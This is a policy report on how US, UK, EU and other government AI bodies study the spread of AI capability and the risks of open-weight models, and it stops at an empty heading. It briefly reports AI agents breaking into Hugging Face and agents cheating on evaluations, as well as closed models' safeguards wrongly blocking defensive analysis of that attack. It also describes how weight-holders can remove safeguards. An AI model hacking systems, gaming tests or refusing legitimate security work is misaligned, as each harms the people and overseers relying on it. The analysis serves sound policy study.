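# Government AI standards bodies and the study of AI diffusion and open-weight risks

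## What AI diffusion means and how capability spreads

AI diffusion is the spread of advanced artificial intelligence from the few companies that first build it to other developers, organisations and individuals. Several governments have bodies that can study it, including the US centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (CAISI, renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026) and the UK AI Security Institute. These bodies test AI models and write guidance, mostly without the power to compel anyone. Models that developers give away for download are a particular concern because governments have few ways to act on them after release.

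### Weights, safeguards and risk

Training a language model gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, which store what the model has learned. Meta's Llama 2 70B has about 70 billion weights, which take up roughly 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can alter the model and run it on suitable hardware.

Open-weight models, such as the Kimi models from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, have weights that anyone can download. Closed models, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a licensed host controls, and users send requests to them. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper that some companies let users take home, while others control every interaction with it.

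An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026) explains that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires access to more than the weights, and that licences vary widely. Some of Alibaba's Qwen models use the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while Kimi K2's licence has extra conditions for certain very large commercial deployments. Breaching a licence gives the developer grounds to sue, but the licence does not technically prevent anyone from running the model.

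Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and access rules meant to stop harmful use. A closed service might refuse to explain how to grow a dangerous pathogen, screen the conversation with a separate filter and ban the account. Someone who has the model's weights can run it without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing.

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they had before. If 20 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a search engine and 35 of 100 do so with a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already pose. If an equally helpful model is already free to download, releasing a second one adds little marginal risk, even though its uplift over the search engine is still 15 points. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI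 Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is unclear how much risk open-weight models will add compared with closed ones.

### Three meanings of "diffusion"

In this report, "diffusion" mainly means capability diffusion, the spread of an AI capability to people other than its original developer. Economists more often use the word to mean adoption, or how widely people use a technology. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of at least 700 million weekly users for leading AI systems. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

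Adoption and capability diffusion don't always happen together. Hundreds of millions of people can use a closed model while its developer keeps the capability and can withdraw it from any of them. A very capable open-weight model may have few users, but each of them has it permanently.

"Diffusion" also appears in the name of a US export rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025. The rule would have limited where companies could send advanced AI chips and the weights of the most capable closed models. It exempted weights that a developer had already published. The department withdrew the rule in May 2025.

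### Open release and distillation

The simplest way for a capability to spread is for a developer to publish the model's weights. Anyone can then download the whole model, and the developer can no longer control it. A government can download and test the model too, but it cannot see what people do with their private copies. Open-weight releases trail the leading closed models by months. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, reports in *Data Insights* that the best open-weight model on its cyber index in autumn 2026 matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

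In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student gains some of the teacher's abilities without the developer needing a copy of the teacher's weights. The teacher's owner controls who can send the model requests and holds the logs that could reveal large-scale collection of its outputs. A government normally depends on the owner to share those logs.

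### Theft of weights

Theft spreads a model's weights just as open release does, but in secret. The main control against it is the developer's own security. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the size of the top open-weight models at about one terabyte. A file of that size takes a little over two hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

Guarding a model's weights is harder than guarding one file, because ordinary training places many copies on many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Barnett adds that an attacker might extract weights through a side channel, meaning physical traces such as a chip's power use, even where tamper-proof logs exist. A developer could keep a forbidden copy more easily than any outsider could.

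Stealing a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the victim may not notice. A government would have to rely on company incident reports and its intelligence services to learn of a theft. Monitoring that starts after training can miss a copy made earlier. If the weights have reached only a small group, Barnett thinks authorities might stop them from spreading further but could hardly verify that no other copy exists. Nobody has yet found a way to prove to another party that a model's weights have been deleted.

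Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues for restraining AI development. His paper cites no confirmed theft of a leading model's weights. His technical points indicate that theft is feasible and hard to detect, but they give no basis for estimating how often it happens.

### Independent catch-up

A developer can also reach a capability without anyone else's weights or outputs, because knowledge spreads through published methods, engineers who change employers, and better ways of preparing data. Hardware gets cheaper too. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), computing per dollar has improved by about 1.5× a year over six decades. No one controls the whole process, though firms can keep methods secret and states can restrict chip sales.

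Researchers call the gain from better methods algorithmic progress. They measure it by how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in a training run) a developer needs to reach a fixed capability. If that amount falls to a third within a year, progress is 3× a year.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale by combining scores from 38 benchmarks. It then assumes that *C* = *k* log *F* + *b*, where *C* is capability, *F* is training compute, *k* is the return on extra compute and *b* is the quality of the methods. When *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). The paper's central values, 0.297 for Δ*b* and 0.168 for *k*, give a reduction of about 6× a year. This figure is uncertain mainly because *k* could be estimated from only three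 families of Meta's Llama models. Using Llama 2 alone gives 4× a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×.

Other studies use different methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) fits lines through the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a regression on 809 models to separate the effects of compute, release date and developer. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports a related quantity, how fast the price of running open-weight models falls at a fixed score on a science test, after adjusting for cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews the literature and ends with its author's own guess.

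| Source | What the figure covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute, many benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Training compute, one benchmark, progress shared by all developers | About 3× (7.5× from early 2023 to late 2024) | Not given here |
| MIRI | Training compute, most efficient models of 2023–2025 | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted mean) | 2–200× around a forecast of 20× for the next year |
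| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Price of running a model | 3.22× | 1.54–6.75× |
| Epoch AI | Training compute, author's judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. Many companies do not publish their training compute, and benchmarks go out of date within a year or two, so a trend line may rest on a handful of models. A comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that dropping two data points lowers the high estimate from about 58× to 44×. Some statistical models also assume that all laboratories have equally good methods at any one time. According to Epoch AI, one critic calculated that this assumption could cause a well-known estimate to overstate the true rate by up to a factor of nine.

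Distillation also complicates estimates of training compute. Analysts usually count the compute used to train the student model but not the teacher, so a capability derived from the teacher can look like independent progress. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, but outsiders cannot always tell which models are distilled.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that costs halve every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one concerns training compute, another is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third comes from the price of running models.

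The width of these ranges matters for policy. If a training run needs $100 million of computing today and hardware improves by 1.5× a year, the same capability would cost about $11 million in computing after two years of algorithmic progress at 2× a year. It would cost about $440,000 at 10× and about $18,000 at 50×. These figures exclude staff, data and failed experiments, but across Epoch AI's range the computing cost falls from one only a company could afford to one a hobbyist could.

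Developers with more compute may also benefit more from better methods. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared older and newer model designs and found that the gains grow with the size of the training run. For a run of 10<sup>16</sup> operations, ten years of innovation might yield only a 20× gain, less than the 32× that the paper attributes to hardware over a decade. Most of the gain at larger scales came from the move to the transformer, the design behind current language models, and from a better balance between model size and training data. However, the experiments stopped at about 10<sup>18</sup> operations, and the paper extrapolates from there to runs 100,000 times larger.

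Mertens and colleagues find that efficiency matters most for smaller models. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest score on their benchmark fell 50-fold. But their "small" model still took about 2.5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, some 250,000 times more than the run in the earlier example. Their finding and the earlier one can both hold if better methods help a well-funded follower a great deal but help someone training from scratch on a few chips only a little. At the frontier, Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of performance to compute, and the training compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period their data cover, which makes it much cheaper to follow the top developers than to lead.

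Governments can observe large data centres. Epoch AI's *Epoch Impact Report 2025* describes tracking them through permits and other public traces, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's AI site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of the largest US site. Smuggled chips leave fewer records. As the compute needed for a given capability falls, developers who are behind can also do more of their catching up in facilities too small to stand out.

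### Why release is irreversible

A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can fix the model behind the service, and every user gets the fix. With an open-weight model, it can only publish a corrected version. The old file keeps working on every machine that has it, and no one has a list of those machines.

Developers also cannot monitor how people use a model on private hardware, because the requests never reach them. CBS News reports that Anthropic found users using Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, banned the accounts and reported them. Anthropic could do this because the requests passed through its own systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites unmonitored misuse and the ease with which weights cross borders as reasons for countries to work together on the problem.

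Hardware requirements only partly limit the spread of AI capability. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a small cluster to run. He considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model "almost impossible" to reverse. He thinks current models are far less dangerous than that, and his plan would let people keep using them.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can log requests and apply filters. Only people with the hardware and skill to run their own copy escape this oversight entirely, and they include the most determined misusers.

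### What openness offers

Many users value open-weight models because the developer no longer controls them. A hospital or bank that runs a model on its own machines does not have to send confidential records to an outside company, and no supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model. The Legal 500 lists cost, control of data and less dependence on foreign providers among the reasons firms adopt open models, and reports that some open-weight models, including several from China, cost a fraction as much as comparable closed ones.

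*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) groups the benefits of open weights under outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption and a broader spread of power. It adds that these benefits depend on how much the developer shares, since a researcher with only the weights can probe a model's behaviour but cannot see its training data.

Open-weight models can help with security work. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, in July 2026, the company tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards misclassified the analysis as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, while accepting that such models carry distinct risks. The Cato Institute, a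 libertarian think tank, argues that open models can increase competition, and that preventing US developers from building competitive ones would make the US AI industry less competitive globally. Several of these advocates have a commercial or political stake in the outcome, but the evidence from the Hugging Face case does not rely on their claims.

### Measuring, standard-setting and regulating

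A public body can measure diffusion, set standards for measuring it, or regulate it. It measures diffusion when, for example, it tests how far a newly released model trails the best closed one. It sets a standard when it specifies how to run such a test, so that results from different laboratories are comparable. It regulates when it requires developers to run the test, or to withhold a model that fails it, and penalises those that refuse.

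Bengio and colleagues find that most AI risk management remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write some practices into law. A standards body's test result therefore does not by itself block or authorise a model's release. It has that effect only if a legislature, a regulator or a customer with a contract attaches consequences to it.

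## The national bodies and their powers, access and independence

The US and UK testing bodies have no legal power over AI developers. They test closed models when the companies agree, and a company that ignores their findings breaks no law. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents and access to models. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine developers that refuse.

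| | CAISSI (US) | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | November 2023, as the US AI Safety Institute | November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute | January 2024 |
| Parent body | NIST, in the Commerce Department | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | European Commission |
| Legal basis | No statute of its own | No statute of its own | Commission decision; powers under the AI Act |
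| Budget | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million a year from a two-year loan | Roughly $80–90 million a year | Part of the Commission's budget |
| Staff | More than two dozen in February 2025 | More than three times the US number in mid-2026 | More than 125 in 2025 |
| Access to closed models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements | Can demand access |
| Power to compel | None | None | Information, evaluations, corrective measures, fines |
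| Duty to publish | None in law | None in law | A list of models with systemic risk, but no test results |

The Commerce Department set up the US body at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Congress never wrote the body's tasks into law, so the next administration could rename it and change its mission by announcement.

### Money and staff

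Two published comparisons of the British and American budgets differ mainly because they use different American figures. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts UK AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, puts it at about eight times. AP counts only the regular $10 million a year. Transformer adds half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which gives about $15 million. The two ratios therefore imply similar British budgets, about $90 million using Transformer's figures and $80 million using AP's. AP's ratio is the better guide to regular funding because the loan runs out.

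Staff numbers are less certain. The figure of more than two dozen US employees comes from a blog's copy of a news report, Awesome Capital's *US AI Safety Institute director leaves* (2025), and AP says people have left since then. Transformer gives the ratio between the two bodies but no headcount for either.

The difference in resources may affect the results. According to Transformer, OpenAI's safety documents for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. The companies write these documents themselves, so some of CAISI's work may be left out.

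CAISSI does more with its budget by working with companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which builds tests for governments and businesses, published 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. They were the first product of a partnership announced 20 months earlier, in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the government chose the subject and that Scale has since tested about 30 leading models on the questions. Scale says it could do the same in any field the government cares about, which would also bring the company more work.

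Members of Congress have sought more money for the centre. Transformer describes a draft bill that would authorise $100 million, and another, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would raise funding to $20 million, the most a House procedural rule allowed. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* estimates that $60 million a year would fund a strong testing operation, including regular evaluations of Chinese models.

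### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models that developers offer in the EU, wherever those developers are based. Putting weights online for download counts as offering a model. The act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Developers of such models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

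Enforcement normally begins with a request for documents. If the response does not show whether the developer has complied, or if the AI Office needs to investigate a systemic risk, the Office can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must then give access to the model through its service or by other technical means, and this access can include the source code. The Commission can then require the developer to fix a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

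A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for one with a turnover of €100 million.

Developers of free and open-source models have fewer duties and do not have to keep the technical documentation that the AI Office can request from other developers. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, so developers of the most capable open-weight models have the full set of duties.

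These powers work better on closed models, because a developer ordered to withdraw an open-weight model cannot recall the copies that people already have. Fines are also hard to collect from a company with few customers or assets in Europe, which may be the case for a foreign laboratory that gives its models away.

The AI Office may have more influence over open weights before they are released. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the training threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The Commission can therefore receive notice while the weights are still private and the developer can still change its plans.

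### Access to closed models

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first US testing agreements in 2024. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after public release and to do related research. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) had reported an earlier agreement between xAI and the US institute.

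The Commerce Department took the May announcement off its website within weeks. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026, says White House officials ordered the removal while finishing an executive order on AI security. The removal does not show that the agreements ended, and the same report says CAISI was still evaluating models internally.

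The agreements give evaluators access to models with their safeguards switched off, which customers cannot buy. If a model refuses to attack a test network, the evaluators learn that its safeguards worked but not whether it could have carried out the attack. The evaluators disabled the system-level safeguards of US closed models to measure the models' maximum capabilities in NIST's joint assessment with the UK, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

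This also makes comparisons with open-weight models fairer, since anyone who runs an open-weight model can get round its safeguards. Outside researchers who test only the public version of a closed model may underestimate its abilities and its lead over open-weight models. They cannot check the government's result without the same access.

A voluntary agreement leaves the company in control of the arrangement. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked in AP's report what role government testing plays when companies are also being encouraged to hire outside evaluators. One answer is that a government can combine test results with intelligence that private firms never see.

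Much of that work now lies outside CAISI, whose mandate covers unclassified evaluations. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told the Treasury Secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Budd (2026) notes in *CAISI Letter* that the order lets the NSA director decide when to share these assessments with developers and researchers. Secrecy keeps the test questions out of training data but prevents outsiders from checking the results. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

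### Hosting open-weight models

Anyone can test a model with public weights without the developer's permission, but they need the hardware to run it. The largest open-weight models take up about one terabyte, so holding one in memory requires at least 13 AI chips with 80 gigabytes each. Evaluators need more chips to run many long tests at once.

In February 2026 NIST published a market survey asking which companies could host AI models for CAISI. According to Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, NIST wanted hosts that could set up newly released models quickly, run them accurately, expand capacity fast and stay reliable. NIST also did not want hosts to keep the data from its tests. Replies were due by 10 March, and NIST expected to request price quotations by the end of that month and possibly award a contract between April and June.

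Accuracy matters because a host can compress a model to save memory or configure it badly, and a low score may then be due to the hosting rather than the model. Data retention matters because leaked questions can end up in the training data of later models.

The way a model is hosted can limit government testing, as it did with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on 23 July, but NIST explains that the hosting setup restricted them to a selection of cyber tests. They estimated the model's overall cyber ability from one benchmark of 41 tasks, so the margin of error was wider than for the other models. The 12 August update still relies on that benchmark for the overall estimate.

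### Other national bodies and the international network

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body that works on software and cybersecurity. The institute publishes guides to evaluating AI systems but cannot compel companies to follow them. Japan's 2025 law promoting AI has no penalties.

South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory. The country's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a statutory basis. The science ministry enforces the act and can fine companies up to 30 million won, or about $20,000. Singapore made an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University its institute in May 2024.

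The nearest Chinese equivalent is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025, which links existing universities, laboratories and state research bodies. Its members do research and represent China abroad. The Cyberspace Administration of China holds the legal power and requires many public AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that in July 2026 President Xi Jinping offered to work with countries in Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a new international body that China is building.

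US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the main network of testing bodies, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. A Just Security article describes it as a place where governments share evaluation methods, and proposes that close partners use it as the basis for regular joint assessments. The article also proposes including testing bodies from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan.

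Open-weight models suit joint testing because every member can run the same model without negotiating access. For the network's first joint test, in November 2024, experts from the US, UK and Singapore used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. The network has no power over developers or its own members, so joint work depends on whether each government is willing to take part. The UK and US also have a bilateral agreement to share research and testing.

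### The US centre from 2023 to 2026

The US AI Safety Institute lost its first director in February 2025, soon after President Trump returned to office. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the administration also targeted the institute in mass firings of probationary employees, who are recent hires with weaker job protection. The institute had escaped the cuts as of early March, which Axios credited to pressure from Congress, support from the tech industry and the expertise of its staff.

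In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* directed the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assigned the centre to assess the abilities of US and foreign AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition. The statement does not mention distillation or open weights, but these assessments cover much of what a study of diffusion needs.

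The centre's emphasis changed more than its daily work. FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its primary role as "more or less the same". Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, objected that a centre designed as industry's main contact would pay less attention to academics and civil society, and said that NIST's earlier work had often neglected bias and discrimination. The statement introduces its three named risks with "such as", which leaves room for others, and the centre has since written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, for example.

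In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer and the Wall Street Journal both link his removal to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic, though the Journal attributes this view to unnamed officials. It is less clear whether Burns then left the centre, because Mitchell's article first said he would and later withdrew the claim. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

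The centre's latest name followed an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* quotes the order's definition, which gives the new term the existing legal meaning of "artificial intelligence". By 12 October news reports were using the name Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 mandate almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI".

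That same day the news site The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and to National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA carried a Reuters summary of the report. A Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross about six months earlier to help run the centre. In November two former officials described a looser arrangement to AP, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both reports describe control moving towards the White House, but neither confirms that the three officials had changed jobs.

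### Whether the centre still publishes its assessments

Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing model assessments. Yet NIST released an assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on July 17 and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on July 23.

The dates explain most of the contradiction. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to halt publication while agencies carried out the new executive order. Transformer's article was online by 16 July, so its claim was still accurate when it appeared. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) says the centre finished the assessment on 8 July, nine days before its public release. The halt was therefore real but lasted only about five weeks for at least some reports. Both July releases concern Chinese models, so officials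 may have lifted the halt altogether or made an exception for foreign systems.

AP wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim is too broad if it covers the whole period since June, because the centre's assessment of GLM-5.2 dates from July. It could be true of the months after August, since the centre's page still featured that assessment in late November. Scale's chemistry test came out in October, but under the company's name.

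Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. In its AI Action Plan, the administration had told CAISI to study these subjects and publish "as appropriate". That wording lets officials decide what to publish, so CAISI can drop a subject from its reports without breaking any rule.

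### Closeness to decision-makers and independence

A White House official told The Information that the three staff members were moved because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions about AI. Earlier events support this. When the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, CAISI had apparently tested the model days before it went offline, and Fall had reportedly heard about its technical abilities. According to Transformer, neither seems to have had much influence on what happened.

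People closer to the president had more influence. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), Amazon took its concerns about Anthropic to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, although he does not directly oversee AI testing. Accurate measurements are of limited use to a government if they do not reach the people making the decision. Some supporters of the move also told AP that it could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

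Critics fear that the White House will alter or play down findings that the tech industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that the administration is presenting model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy, and so drawing attention away from privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Secrecy may also affect which models people choose. In a letter published by Senator Warner's office (2026), senators warned that opaque, case-by-case restrictions on US models could make Chinese models look more predictable.

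Independence matters especially to a body whose guidance is voluntary, because companies and foreign governments have little reason to adopt its tests if they think politics has shaped the results. Just Security argues that testing alongside allies would make it harder for China to dismiss restrictions on its models as American protectionism. That would work only if the allies trusted the American testing.

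However, the centre was not very independent before October. It has always belonged to a department run by a political appointee. The State Department's head of AI diplomacy at the time, who wrote the Just Security article, saw CAISI test DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, within a week of its release in January 2025. The results then stayed inside the government for months because the Commerce Department's leaders could not decide what to do with them. Keeping the staff at Commerce would not prevent another such delay.

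UK AISI shows that a testing body can be close to government and still publish a great deal. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, as interim director. Just Security describes its publication record as extensive. The comparison is imperfect, because until 2026 that record covered only US systems, and the British government has less to lose when a test reflects badly on an American company.

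The main danger is therefore the power to block a report, more than where the staff work. A fixed publication deadline, with written reasons for any exception, would protect the centre's findings in either building. The case for secrecy is also weaker for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a hostile government can download an open-weight model and test it without help. Withholding a general score mainly keeps it from businesses and public bodies deciding whether to use the model. Secrecy is easier to justify for classified test questions or instructions for defeating safeguards.

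OpenAI and Republican Senator Ted Budd have defended CAISI. OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, since security agencies might delay its releases more than a civilian body relying on voluntary agreements would. Budd supports the NSA's involvement but asks that CAISI work alongside it and publish where possible.

Congress could give the centre firmer protection. The AI Security and Innovation Act would write its current functions into law and order a study of whether to move it out of NIST. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it is still unclear what form any AI legislation will take, and that some incoming committee leaders are resisting a special AI panel to protect their own jurisdictions.

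## How voluntary AI standards are made and come to bind

NIST writes its voluntary AI guidance after taking public comments. The guidance gains force when someone with power over a company adopts it, such as a government buyer, a business customer, a legislature, an insurer, or a court deciding whether the company took reasonable care.

### From executive order to draft

NIST sometimes writes guidance because the president orders it. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to write guidelines for testing "dual-use foundation models". These are general-purpose models with at least tens of billions of weights that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert produce a biological weapon. A Federal Register notice cites the order as the basis for the resulting guidance,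 NIST AI 800-1.

The US AI Safety Institute, as the centre was then called, took about nine months to produce a first draft of its guidelines on misuse risk. According to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), NIST announced the draft on 26 July 2024 and accepted comments until 9 September. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* reports that more than 70 experts from industry, universities and civil society responded. They had no vote on the changes, which NIST decided. It published a second draft on 15 January 2025 and took comments until 15 March.

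President Trump revoked the executive order five days after the second draft came out. In June 2026, that draft was still the latest entry on the guidance in NIST's list of news about the centre. The list may be incomplete, but if there was no final version by then, the document had been in draft for almost two years. NIST has finished other guides much faster. On the day it announced this one's first draft, it published final versions of three guides it had released as drafts earlier that year. The change of administration therefore probably explains more of the delay than the drafting process does.

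### What NIST asks of developers who release weights

The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), covers a model's whole life. NIST advises developers to work out how people might misuse a model before they train it, protect it from theft where necessary, test it, add safeguards, watch for misuse and publish what they have done. For each practice, NIST lists documents that developers could use to show they followed the advice.

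Much of the advice on open weights concerns the period before release. NIST suggests that developers first offer the model through a service, where they can see its effects and still withdraw it. It also advises them to consider what an attacker could do with direct access to the weights, by testing the model without its safeguards and after further training. They can also train the model in ways that make the safeguards harder to remove.

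NIST asks developers to keep a channel open for reports of misuse after a model's weights are public. Developers should also ask hosting sites to monitor for misuse, and should work with those sites to counter modified versions that people distribute for harmful purposes. A developer that cannot reduce access to a model should plan how any misuse will affect its later releases.

NIST also tells developers to assess a model's marginal risk. This protects them from blame for dangers that existed before the model's release. But if many developers release models one after another, and each compares its model with the latest one available, each increase in risk can look small while the total increase is large.

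### What commenters objected to and what changed

The software trade association SIIA objected that the first draft assumed all dual-use models were alike. It also wanted NIST to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed for carrying them out. The Center for Data Innovation, in ITIF's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), asked NIST to distinguish predictable risks from those that depend on context. It also asked for a way to report misuse after deployment and advice on systems in which several AI models interact.

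NIST says it revised the guidance to put more emphasis on marginal risk, make it useful to developers of open models, and advise other companies in the supply chain, such as hosting sites. NIST also added appendices on test methods, chemical and biological misuse, and cyberattacks. In a new footnote, it concedes that some objectives may be hard to achieve fully given the current state of the science, which partly meets SIIA's request.

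Groups with different aims were pleased with the result. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for binding safety rules, also welcomed several changes that matched its earlier feedback.

NIST's announcement leaves out some changes that weakened the text between the first draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), and the second.

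| Subject | July 2024 draft | January 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Set a threshold for each way an attacker might misuse the model | Match the model's expected capabilities to safeguards |
| Deployment with too much risk | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Model that safeguards cannot adequately protect | Change the plan or do not develop the model | Change the plan, and delay development if necessary |
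| Publishing weights | Consider when this is appropriate | Consider offering the model through a service first |
| Teams that attack the safeguards | Rely on independent outside experts | Consider independence along with other qualities |

The most important change is that the 2025 draft no longer recommends that a company define an unacceptable level of risk for each threat, though it still refers to the company's "risk tolerance". Without that threshold, a company can more easily decide how much risk to accept after it has seen the test results.

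### Guidance on benchmarks and monitoring

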